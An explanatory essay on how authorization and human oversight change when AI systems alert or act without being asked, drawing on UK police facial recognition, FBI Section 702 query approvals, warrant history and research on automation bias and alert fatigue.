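# Authorizing AI Systems That Alert or Act Without Being Asked

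## How does AI that waits for a question differ from AI that speaks or acts first?

Some AI systems produce a result only when a person asks for one, while others monitor a stream of video, medical readings or messages and send an alert or take an action when something in the stream meets a condition. Many rules for overseeing AI assume that a person decides to use the system, gives a reason, obtains approval and then receives a result. These rules may not apply when a system alerts or acts without a request.

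British police use facial recognition in both ways to find wanted people. A detective who has a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a video doorbell, can submit it for a search. The software compares the face with stored pictures and lists the most similar ones. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports more than 25,000 searches a month. Live facial recognition alerts officers without anyone submitting a picture. A camera films the people in a street, software compares their faces with a list, and officers nearby get a message when a listed person walks past. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using the live version as of March 2026. Police tried out fixed live cameras in Croydon,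 in south London, between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) attributes 173 arrests to them.

The database search is query-driven, meaning that it produces a result only when a person asks for one. The street camera is push-driven, meaning that it determines when to send an alert or take an action, within settings that people chose earlier. A police force can move from queries to alerts without changing its purpose, as happened in New Orleans, but the move changes who is examined. The detective searches for one face that the police have already connected with an incident, while the camera scans everyone who passes.

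The distinction depends on who starts the process and has little to do with speed or place. Some Welsh officers use a phone app to photograph a person they have stopped and check the person's identity on the spot. The check takes only moments, but it is still a query because an officer chose to make it.

### The steps between a query and an unrequested action

Researchers in human-computer interaction have long argued over how much initiative to leave to the user. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a daily-planning assistant, describes Isbell and Pierce's continuum, which runs from the user doing everything to the system acting on the user's behalf. For authorization, the useful way to divide that range is by which choices the user makes and which the system makes.

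| Step | Who chooses the moment? | Who chooses the target? | Who chooses the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | The person asking | The person asking | The person who reads the result |
| Saved query that keeps running | A schedule or event that a person named in advance | The person who saved the query | The person who reads the results |
| Alert | The system, when its data meet a condition | People set the list or category; the system picks out the case | The person who receives the alert |
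| Proposal awaiting approval | The system | The system, within its settings | The system drafts it; a person accepts or refuses |
| Action reported afterwards | The system | The system, within its settings | The system; a person can review it and perhaps undo it |

A saved query begins to separate the request from the result. Suppose the detective asks for the same search to run every night on newly added arrest photographs. The question is still the detective's, but nobody chooses when each answer arrives, and the search keeps running even if the reason for it lapses. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, describe commercial coding agents that already work this way, starting on a schedule or when a set event occurs in a code repository. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, files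 or payment services.) They call these agents "scheduled" and place them between reactive and situation-aware agents. Reactive agents run only on a prompt, while situation-aware agents monitor events continuously, weigh the benefit of speaking against the harm of interrupting, and adjust to the developer's reactions. Of the five deployed products they compared in spring 2026, four were scheduled and one was reactive. They relied on public documentation, so a product may do more than its makers describe.

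When an AI system issues an alert without being asked, a person decides only how to respond and may have little time to do so. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reported that Facewatch, a facial recognition company serving UK shops, would soon notify police about four seconds after a flagged shopper came through the door. That leaves shop staff almost no time to consider whether the police should come at all.

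An agent that drafts a payment and waits for approval is proposing an action. It shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve an action before the agent takes it. An agent that makes the payment and tells the user that evening has skipped the prompt, and the user's remaining control depends on whether the bank can reverse the transfer.

The table mixes two properties that can vary separately. Bui and Evangelopoulos use "autonomy" for acting without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent that spends six hours rewriting a program alone at a developer's request is highly autonomous but still query-driven. The street camera starts the exchange but can only send a message. The last two steps in the table combine initiative with some power to act.

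A single product can also sit at more than one step. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of voice agents, counts any initiative an agent takes without a human prompt as proactive, even in the middle of a conversation the user began. For example, an agent might send a report its user requested and also point out a calendar clash the user hadn't asked about. Since the same software can produce both kinds of result within a minute, a rule about requests has to apply to each result.

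### What researchers mean by a proactive intervention

Research on AI agents usually calls systems that speak or act first "proactive", but the term has no settled meaning. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that designers apply it to simple reminders and recommendations, which work quite differently from systems that anticipate a person's goals. *PASK* (2026) defines passive AI as acting only after an explicit query, and proactive AI as having to infer the need from the situation.

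*Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), gives the most exact definition of a proactive intervention. It compares the intervention with the task already set by a current request or a preset rule. The system must add something that the task did not already entail, such as an occasion for helping, a time to start, a subgoal or a commitment to some outside action. It must have had a real alternative, such as staying silent. It must have chosen the action based on its beliefs about what the user wants, what the situation is and what would result. Its aim must also include a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task. Choosing how to word a requested answer does not qualify.

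*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, draws a similar distinction based on instructions. Ferreira defines behaviour as proactive when no current instruction prompted it and the agent's assessment of the situation meets a threshold. An instruction counts only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent and tells the agent to act now. The threshold is higher for risky or sensitive matters and lower in an emergency. Ferreira calls proactive behaviour governed if it also stays within what policy permits.

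These definitions exclude an ordinary thermostat. It switches on the heating without a command at that moment, but, as Ferreira puts it, "the threshold is fixed, nothing is appraised". Whoever set the temperature had already decided whether the heating would come on, under what condition and in what way. Ferreira calls such behaviour "triggered", which is neither commanded nor proactive. Tang and colleagues treat a timer the same way because, although it goes off unprompted, its user fixed the trigger in advance. However, Zargham and colleagues include among their examples of proactive systems a thermostat that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating ahead of them.

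Standing instructions are harder to classify. Suppose a parent tells an assistant in September to pass on anything urgent from the school, and in November the assistant interrupts a meeting with a message. Ferreira holds that a standing rule "authorizes but does not command", so the November message can be proactive even though the parent permitted it in September. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, also counts acting on preferences the user stated earlier as proactive, and adds that users are more likely to understand the reasons for such actions. But under Tang and colleagues' definition, a preset rule is part of the task, and an action that the rule fully determines is not proactive.

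Much of the disagreement can be resolved by looking at how much the instruction left open. "Remind me at seven" leaves the system nothing to judge. "Tell me when the balance falls below £100" lets events determine the timing, but still requires no judgment from the system. "Anything urgent" requires the system to judge whether each incoming message is urgent, so the parent who gave that one instruction has in effect permitted hundreds of judgments without seeing any of them.

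By these tests, the street camera is triggered, like a thermostat, rather than proactive. Its software makes a sophisticated estimate of how closely two faces resemble each other, but it sends an alert whenever the score passes a fixed mark, without assessing whether the alert is worth sending. An oversight rule that used the researchers' definition of "proactive" would not cover the camera. The term "push-driven" is deliberately wider and covers both triggered and proactive behaviour, because both deliver a result that nobody requested at that moment.

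The agent definitions are also written for an assistant that serves a user. With a police camera, the user is the police, not the passer-by, so any benefit the user endorses is a benefit to the police. Ferreira recognizes that this problem arises even with personal assistants, because the person who authorizes an agent cannot consent for the colleagues, visitors and bystanders its microphones and cameras also pick up.

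### Who authorizes a result that nobody requested?

When an AI system alerts or acts without being asked, someone has usually authorized it earlier. Authorization is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that a use or action may go ahead. Per-decision authorization covers one particular use or action before it happens, such as a supervisor's approval of one face search. Standing authorization covers all future uses or actions that meet stated conditions. Even a thermostat, which fails every test of proactivity, has standing authorization. Ferreira describes its temperature setting as a minimal mandate, because the person who chose the setting gave the device its task and can change or cancel that task at will.

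The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police forces in England and Wales, defines the authorising officer for live facial recognition as the person, usually a superintendent or above, who authorises a deployment. Under the College's *Watchlist* guidance, that officer should also approve the criteria for the watchlist, which is the list of people, vehicles or things that a monitoring system looks for, and should tie those criteria to an operation or a defined policing objective. The officer therefore approves a place, a period and a description of who belongs on the list, but no one approves each comparison of a passer-by with it.

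Another setting is the alert threshold, the score above which a system sends an alert or acts. In police facial recognition, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software at the settings police use. *Police use of facial recognition* reports that the software had an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 images.

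To judge how far to trust an alert, an officer also needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends on how many people in the crowd are on the list. Suppose 60,000 people pass the camera and ten of them are listed. At the tested rates, the software flags about nine of the ten, plus about ten people who are not listed, so slightly under half the alerts are correct. If a hundred people in a crowd of the same size were listed, roughly nine in ten alerts would be correct. According to the factsheet, false alerts have been much rarer in practice, which would raise both figures. People choose the street before the scanning starts, and that choice can matter as much as the quality of the software.

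The override rate is the share of alerts that recipients dismiss. A high rate may mean that the alerts are poor, or it may reflect alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

An AI agent's permissions can also expand by accident. A user who has accepted ten suggestions in a row seems likely to accept the next, and a system that learns from behaviour might mistake that pattern for consent. Tang and colleagues rule this out in their model by keeping a separate record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, change or withdrawal can alter that record. The agent may then choose whether to stay silent, ask or act, but only within those limits.

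### Authorization, oversight and accountability

Authorization determines whether an action may happen, oversight is watching it as it happens or examining it later, and accountability is answering for it. In a live facial recognition deployment, different people do these jobs. The superintendent authorizes the deployment, an operator follows the alerts as they come in, and the inspectorate of constabulary monitors forces and reports on them over a longer period. The Independent Office for Police Conduct holds officers accountable, and it can use the deployment record, which the College of Policing defines as covering the legal basis, the reasons for the watchlist, the authorising officer and the outcomes.

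Authorization, alerts, logging and oversight can each exist without the others. A superintendent can authorize an operation and never see an alert from it. A system can log every step it takes, which may help a later inquiry but provides no oversight while nobody reads the log. The British government calls the present oversight of police facial recognition fragmented. In November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog to strengthen oversight, which could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. It also announced a law that would set a condition on authorization by allowing police to use the technology only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area.

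The officer who checks a facial recognition alert authorizes the response to it, but not the scan that produced it. *Police use of facial recognition* maintains that the technology "is not automated decision making", because a police officer always decides what to do about a match. That is a fair description of the stop and the arrest, but by the time the officer looks at the screen, the software has already compared that face and those of other people in the street with the watchlist, under the superintendent's earlier approval.

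One company may have the power to permit an AI agent to act while another has the power to stop it. Ferreira gives the example of a vendor that runs an agent on a customer's authority. The customer can withdraw the agent's permission to act, and the vendor can shut the agent down. Under Ferreira's scheme, the agent is accountable to the customer while the permission stands. If an agent acts without anyone's permission, its current owner is responsible for it.

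## What does a rule that a person must authorize each use achieve?

Per-decision authorization stops the uses that an approver refuses, but much of its effect comes from the need to ask. Suppose a detective must send a supervisor a written request before running a suspect's picture through a database. The detective has to give a reason before knowing the result, and so cannot use the result to justify the search afterwards. Because each request covers one person, the supervisor can check whether the reason fits that person. Writing the request takes a few minutes, which may be enough to discourage searches the detective does not much need. The request also includes the detective's name and stays on file, as Form 357 did for face searches in New Orleans. An auditor can later count the requests and check a sample to see how many had a poor reason.

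Some of these benefits remain when the system acts without being asked. A street camera can log every alert, probably more reliably than a busy officer fills in forms, but the auditor is then counting alerts instead of decisions to look for somebody. The superintendent is still responsible, but only for the deployment as a whole.

The reason and the target are stated only in general terms, as criteria for a whole watchlist, and nobody has to explain why the police should check this person today. An officer who writes a reason after the alert arrives already knows the result. Scanning the ten-thousandth face takes no more effort than scanning the first, so effort no longer limits volume. Someone has to set a deliberate limit instead, such as a higher alert threshold, a shorter watchlist or fewer hours of operation.

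### Search warrants and physicians' orders

English and American law came to require a named target after long experience with general warrants, which let officers search or arrest without specifying whom or where. In 1763 a British minister ordered the arrest of the unnamed writers, printers and publishers of an issue of *The North Briton*, a newspaper that had attacked the government. His messengers arrested nearly fifty people, and English courts held such warrants unlawful in the lawsuits that followed. In the American colonies, customs officers carried writs of assistance, which let them search buildings for smuggled goods. These writs were standing authorizations with very few conditions, and they stayed valid until six months after the king's death. An officer did not have to explain to a judge why he suspected a particular house.

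The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, allows a warrant only on probable cause, so a reason must exist before the search. Someone must swear to the facts and is then answerable for them. The warrant must also describe the place officers will search and the people or things they will seize, a condition lawyers call particularity. The Supreme Court held in *Marron v. United States* (1927) that this description should leave officers no discretion about what to take. But in practice, judges accept fairly broad descriptions of business records in fraud cases, and American police conduct many searches without a warrant, for example when the occupant consents.

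A police watchlist is particular about whom officers want to find, but not about whom the camera scans.

A physician's order applies a similar idea to treatment. A hospital drug order ordinarily names one patient, the drug, the dose, the route and how often to give it, and the prescriber signs and dates it. A pharmacist or nurse can compare the order with the patient's record and question a dose that is safe for most people but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. The order names the patient so that a clinician has to consider that person before anyone treats them, whereas a warrant names its target to keep officers away from people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

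The two institutions also differ in who decides. A judge with no stake in the investigation rules on a police officer's application, whereas the physician who wants a treatment also authorizes it, and the colleagues who carry it out check that decision. An order can also leave some choices open. A prescription for a painkiller "as needed" lets a nurse decide when to give it, for a stated symptom and up to a maximum dose. A standing order can cover every patient who meets certain conditions. As orders become more general, the physician considers less about each patient in advance.

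### FBI searches for Americans' communications

The FBI has used both forms of per-decision authorization, a reason recorded by the searcher and a second person's approval, for searches of a disputed database of communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Americans write to foreigners, so the agencies also collect many Americans' messages. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of this material using an American's name, phone number or email address. Officials call this a U.S. person query, a term that also covers searches for permanent residents and some companies and associations.

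Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence that the agencies want, such as information on terrorism. The court also reviews the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling the data and running queries. It does not approve individual targets, which the agencies choose under those rules. The director's office estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, and the FBI received data on about 3% of them.

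The other level applies to each query. According to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and design the query to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. Collection therefore has standing authorization, while each search requires a separate decision.

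For years the FBI applied the query rules badly. Until 2019 its staff did not have to write down why a query about an American was justified, although staff at the other agencies did. FBI staff could also run many names together in a "batch job" with a single reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. The search systems also included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, and some staff searched it without knowing. Justice Department lawyers found improper queries about members of Congress, people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

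In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that a query searched Section 702 data only if the user chose to include it. From June 2021 a batch job of 100 or more queries also needed an FBI lawyer's approval. In 2022 the FBI started requiring the deputy director's approval for queries about politicians and the news media. In 2023 it required a lawyer's approval for every batch job and introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. It also made users write their reason before running a query about an American, because some had found ways to read the results without giving one.

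Congress went further in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each query about an American in advance, unless the query could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. So far, the FBI has accepted approval only from lawyers. The act also banned most queries made solely to find evidence of a crime and required the Justice Department to audit every recorded query about an American within 180 days.

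The official counts fell dramatically over this period. They treat repeated use of the same search term as one query.

| Twelve months ending in November | FBI queries about Americans | Change from previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* highlights the 94% drop between 2022 and 2025. The drop from 2021 is even larger, but 2021 is a misleading baseline because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs in a single investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. The count fell by 86% from 2020 to 2022.

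The change of default probably explains much of that early fall. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021 and found a "precipitous decline" for which it saw no other apparent explanation. Before the change, the software searched Section 702 data even when users did not intend to search it. Afterward, users had to select an option on the screen, which took very little effort but made every search of the data a deliberate choice. The decline supports the claim that requiring deliberate requests limits the number of searches, but it is little evidence of what a supervisor's or lawyer's approval adds.

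The fall from 57,094 queries to 5,518 is a better test of the approval rule, because the default had changed more than two years before. But the rule that lawyers must approve every query about an American began almost five months into the 2024 counting year, and other changes came at about the same time. Congress had banned most searches for evidence of crime, and the penalties were still fairly new. In September 2023, the FBI also removed Section 702 data from a large search system that staff had used for batch jobs.

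These causes are hard to separate in the figures for batch jobs. FBI staff ran 153 batch jobs in the nine months from March 2022 but only one in the six months from September 2023. Lawyers' approval became compulsory for all batch jobs that September, and FBI witnesses partly credited the rule for the drop. But the FBI also took the data out of the older system that month. Batch jobs have since resumed on a small scale. ODNI counts 3,486 queries run through them in the year to November 2025, so one lawyer's approval can still cover many searches.

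According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, nobody has analysed why queries fell. Its witnesses suggested that staff were put off by the written justifications and long approval forms, by repeated questions from auditors, and by fear of the penalties for improper searches, which some called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran queries said they were reluctant themselves, though several had heard of colleagues who were. Many queries return nothing, so even a little paperwork could make them seem not worth running. Queries rose in 2025 while the approval rule was still in place, which suggests that the total also depends on the need for searches.

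The counts for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. A filter in the FBI's main system let users choose a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers became concerned that using the filter legally counted as a query, and they later concluded that it did. The software had not recorded these uses as queries or asked users for approval and a reason. The FBI switched off the filter in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts.

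Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme on a law and policy website, argues that the real totals are therefore unknown. This is correct, but the fall may still be real. It would take more than 50,000 unrecorded searches in 2024 to cancel out that year's drop, and even more if staff were already using the filter in 2023, because that year's figure would also be too low. The article also points out that the FBI changed its counting method, which makes the fall after 2022 look steeper when measured from the older published figure of around 200,000. The table avoids that problem by using the newer method for 2022 and later years.

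As the number of searches fell, the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024. But if only about 3% of searches were improper in 2022, most of the searches that had disappeared by 2024 would probably have been lawful. Several FBI and Justice Department officials feared that staff were no longer running searches they should run and might miss a threat. The paperwork appears to discourage searches in general, and an approver or the searcher must still judge which ones are proper.

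Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the collection did not stop. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that the law lets collection continue until the court's latest yearly authorization expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gave that date as 17 March 2027. As of 20 November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden demanded major reforms, and their aims included a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the extension to the annual defence bill. A standing authorization can thus remain in force after the law behind it has lapsed, whereas a rule that a person must authorize each use at least requires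 someone to decide again each time.

### Was approval only a formality?

Sceptics doubt that approval has ever done much, because approvers rarely refuse. Their usual example is the surveillance court, which also rules on applications to monitor particular people inside the United States. It turned down 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. ODNI counted 278 orders on individual surveillance in 2025 and described one refusal. The judges refused because they found too little evidence that a foreign power or its agents were using each of the places or accounts the FBI wanted to monitor.

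The FBI's own rules also support the sceptics. When the bureau first required reasons for queries in 2019, users could pick one from a drop-down menu. The surveillance court doubted whether choosing a ready-made phrase amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a blank text box in late 2021. A menu still records the search and who is responsible for it, but users can pick a reason without thinking about the person they are searching for.

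The main reply is that refusal rates leave out the requests that nobody makes. An agent may drop the idea of a search if they expect a lawyer to reject it or cannot think of a reason to write down. The approver may refuse almost nothing because weak requests never arrive. Refusal rates also leave out requests that applicants improve after questioning. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told a senator that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantively because of the court's inquiries or actions. In February 2025 the court refused a plan to collect intelligence on the drug trade under Section 702 because two agencies' rules did not protect Americans clearly enough. It approved the plan in April after the government amended the rules.

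This reply is persuasive, but it can excuse too much, since people who don't ask may be evading the rule. From 2018, Congress required the FBI to obtain a court order before opening the results of certain searches that looked only for evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several breaches of the requirement. A refusal rate cannot show whether staff gave up such searches or ran them without permission, so the only way to tell is to audit what they did.

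The later audits suggest that evasion was rare for queries about Americans. Justice Department lawyers examined 9,089 such queries, counting repeated terms, from the year after the 2024 act. They found 49 that met the legal standard but lacked the required approval, nearly half of them from the first two months. Another 68 fell short of the legal standard, mostly because users made typing errors or left out agreed limits on the search, and only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The lawyers also looked for queries about Americans that staff had labelled as being about foreigners, which would have avoided the approval rule. They found 64 among 10,667 queries in reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on these findings rather than checking individual queries itself. Neither audit could include the filter searches that the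 system had failed to record.

Critics still object that FBI employees are approving their colleagues' searches. Just Security argues that the Fourth Amendment depends on review by a neutral judge, and that internal lawyers can't replace one. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated searching Section 702 data for information about Americans as a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the data. A district court then ruled that the searches in that case were unconstitutional without a warrant or a recognized exception. A proposal to require court approval for such searches failed in the House of Representatives by a single vote in 2024. The government used to argue that warrants would overwhelm the courts, but Just Security replies that this is much less convincing if the FBI now runs only a few thousand searches a year.

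Paul Abbate, who was the most senior approver in the FBI's system as deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had declined several sensitive queries because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Abbate also sent requests back for narrowing, and some waited weeks or months for a decision. But the FBI keeps no record of the requests its deputy director rejects, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate or check whether similar requests receive similar answers. The Inspector General's office recommended keeping such a record, perhaps in a simple spreadsheet. The FBI declined, arguing that only approved requests lead to searches.

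## Why does human approval weaken when the system chooses the moment?

A police officer who checks a facial recognition alert, or a doctor who decides whether to act on a warning, still authorizes the response. But this check tends to be weaker than approval of a request. Many alerts are false because the people or events the system looks for are rare. Alerts may also arrive faster than anyone can check them. The person sees the machine's answer before forming a view, and the alert can leave a record that makes ignoring it hard to defend.

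### Rare targets make many alerts false

Suppose a street camera scans 100,000 faces in a day, and ten of them belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the listed people and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 others. It sends about nine correct alerts and ten false ones, so about 47% of its alerts are correct. The share is that low, despite the small error rate, because 99,990 of the faces belong to people who aren't on the list.

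If only five listed people pass, the camera sends four or five correct alerts and still about ten false ones, so the positive predictive value falls to 31%. With one listed person it is 8%. The relationship is easiest to see in odds:

*odds that an alert is correct = (listed people ÷ other people) × (detection rate ÷ false alert rate)*

In the example, the software's detection rate divided by its false alert rate is 9,000, and the street has about one listed person for every 10,000 others. Multiplying 9,000 by 1/10,000 gives odds of 0.9 to 1 that an alert is correct, or nine correct alerts for every ten false ones. Halving the number of listed people on the street halves the odds. To restore them, the police would have to halve the false alert rate, which usually means missing more wanted people.

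A query often starts from much better odds. Suppose a witness points out a man in a café as a wanted burglar and has a one-in-ten chance of being right. If an officer photographs the man and software with the same error rates reports a match, the odds that the match is correct are 1 to 9 multiplied by 9,000, or 1,000 to 1. The real odds would be lower, because a man mistaken for the burglar probably looks like him, and software also makes more mistakes with similar faces. Even so, requiring a reason before each search also makes the results more trustworthy.

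The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the accuracy of the test while overlooking how rare the target is. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a paper in which Axelsson applied the idea to software that detects intruders on computer networks. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), such software often has false alarm rates above 95%, so security analysts have to check hundreds or thousands of false alarms.

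People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

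Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers also miss targets more often when they are rare, and describes this effect as hard to reduce.

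But the low-prevalence effect depends on what share of the alerts are correct. In the example, only one face in 10,000 belongs to a listed person, but nearly half of the alerts are correct, so an officer who looks only at alerts sees wanted people quite often. The effect is more likely to return when very few alerts are correct, as with a single listed person in the crowd. It could also return when nearly all alerts are correct, because the officer then has to notice the machine's rare mistakes.

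Experiments on identity checks support this second worry. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants looked for pairs of faces that showed two different people. They missed about 25% of the mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. As software becomes more accurate, people may therefore be less likely to catch its remaining errors. They could likewise miss harmful actions in an AI agent's permission prompts if almost every action it proposes is harmless.

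### Checking each alert takes time

If an officer needs three minutes to compare the pictures, look at the person and decide what to do, the 19 alerts in the example take 57 minutes, including 30 minutes on false alerts. One officer can manage that easily. But adding cameras or lowering the alert threshold creates more work, and the force may not add officers to handle it. The table assumes that each camera scans 100,000 faces and produces nine correct alerts a day, and that one officer handles all the alerts in an eight-hour shift.

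| Set-up | Alerts a day | Work at three minutes each | Time available per alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One camera, one false alert per 10,000 faces | 19 | 57 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Twenty cameras, one false alert per 10,000 faces | 380 | 19 hours | 76 seconds |
| Twenty cameras, one false alert per 1,000 faces | 2,180 | 109 hours | 13 seconds |

These averages overstate the time available to review each alert, because alerts do not arrive evenly. Two may come in the same minute after an hour with none. A passer-by also walks out of reach soon after the alert, however quiet the day has been, whereas a detective can leave a list of search results until the afternoon.

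People who are overloaded may pay less attention or rely on the machine. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a largely theoretical paper, suggests that people may respond less to a system's recommendations when they receive more than they can act on, and links this to alert fatigue where many alerts are false.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their average accuracy from 65% to 79%. They changed their answers on 18% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 15% of those they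 saw for ten, so they relied on the system somewhat more when they had less time.

When the system was wrong, participants who had been right often switched to its answer. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% when they had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten. The difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each time limit, so it is unclear from this experiment whether haste makes people accept more mistakes. Final accuracy was only slightly higher with more time, at 78% after two seconds and 80% after ten, and remained far below the system's own.

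Human review is difficult partly because false alerts tend to be hard cases. From a large crowd, the software picks out the few people who most resemble somebody on the list. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces as the software, which makes them poor at correcting it. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports on people checking lists of similar faces that software had chosen from a passport database. They made errors over 50% of the time when looking for an adult, and trained passport officers did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners are reliably better, but a police force is unlikely to have one for every camera.

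Clinicians seem to have a similar problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Three minutes per alert may therefore be too short for the alerts that most need checking.

A quick decision can still be a careful one. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, found that programmers took significantly less time to interpret suggestions an AI assistant volunteered than answers they had requested. The study interprets this as greater efficiency, because the suggestions fitted the work in progress. But the programmers mostly asked for information, whereas the volunteered suggestions contained more ready-to-use code. The shorter time may reflect this difference in content, and people may also have checked the suggestions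 less thoroughly.

### The machine's answer comes first

A detective who submits a picture has already looked at it and may know what a convincing match would look like, whereas an officer who receives an alert sees the proposed match straight away. People often adjust too little from the first answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one way that automation bias can arise.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether holding back an AI system's answer helps. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they had to click for the suggestion, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. Another version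 had no AI.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people accepted its answer 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% if they had to click, choose first or wait before seeing it. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time when the answer appeared immediately, 27% when it was held back and 49% without any AI.

This only partly supports making people ask. The three ways of holding the answer back did not differ significantly, so the pause for thought may help more than the request itself, and a push-driven system could include a pause. Holding the answer back also left overall accuracy about the same, at 57% compared with 56%, so the gains on the AI's errors were presumably offset by losses on other cases. But an approver's main job is to catch errors, and someone who accepts every alert adds nothing to the software's decision, even if the software is usually right.

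More recent experiments confirm that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online volunteers made decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestions made more errors than a control group that did not see them. When the AI supplied only a label, the tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the volunteers on about 76%.

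Experience gives some protection against following wrong AI suggestions, though perhaps not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so these figures do not predict how radiologists perform with a real product.

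The benefit of judging before seeing the AI's answer is less clear. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays. Eleven saw the software's findings immediately, while eight first recorded a provisional diagnosis. Those who saw the findings immediately agreed with 71% of the software's flags, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, they did better than the others when the software was right and worse when it was wrong.

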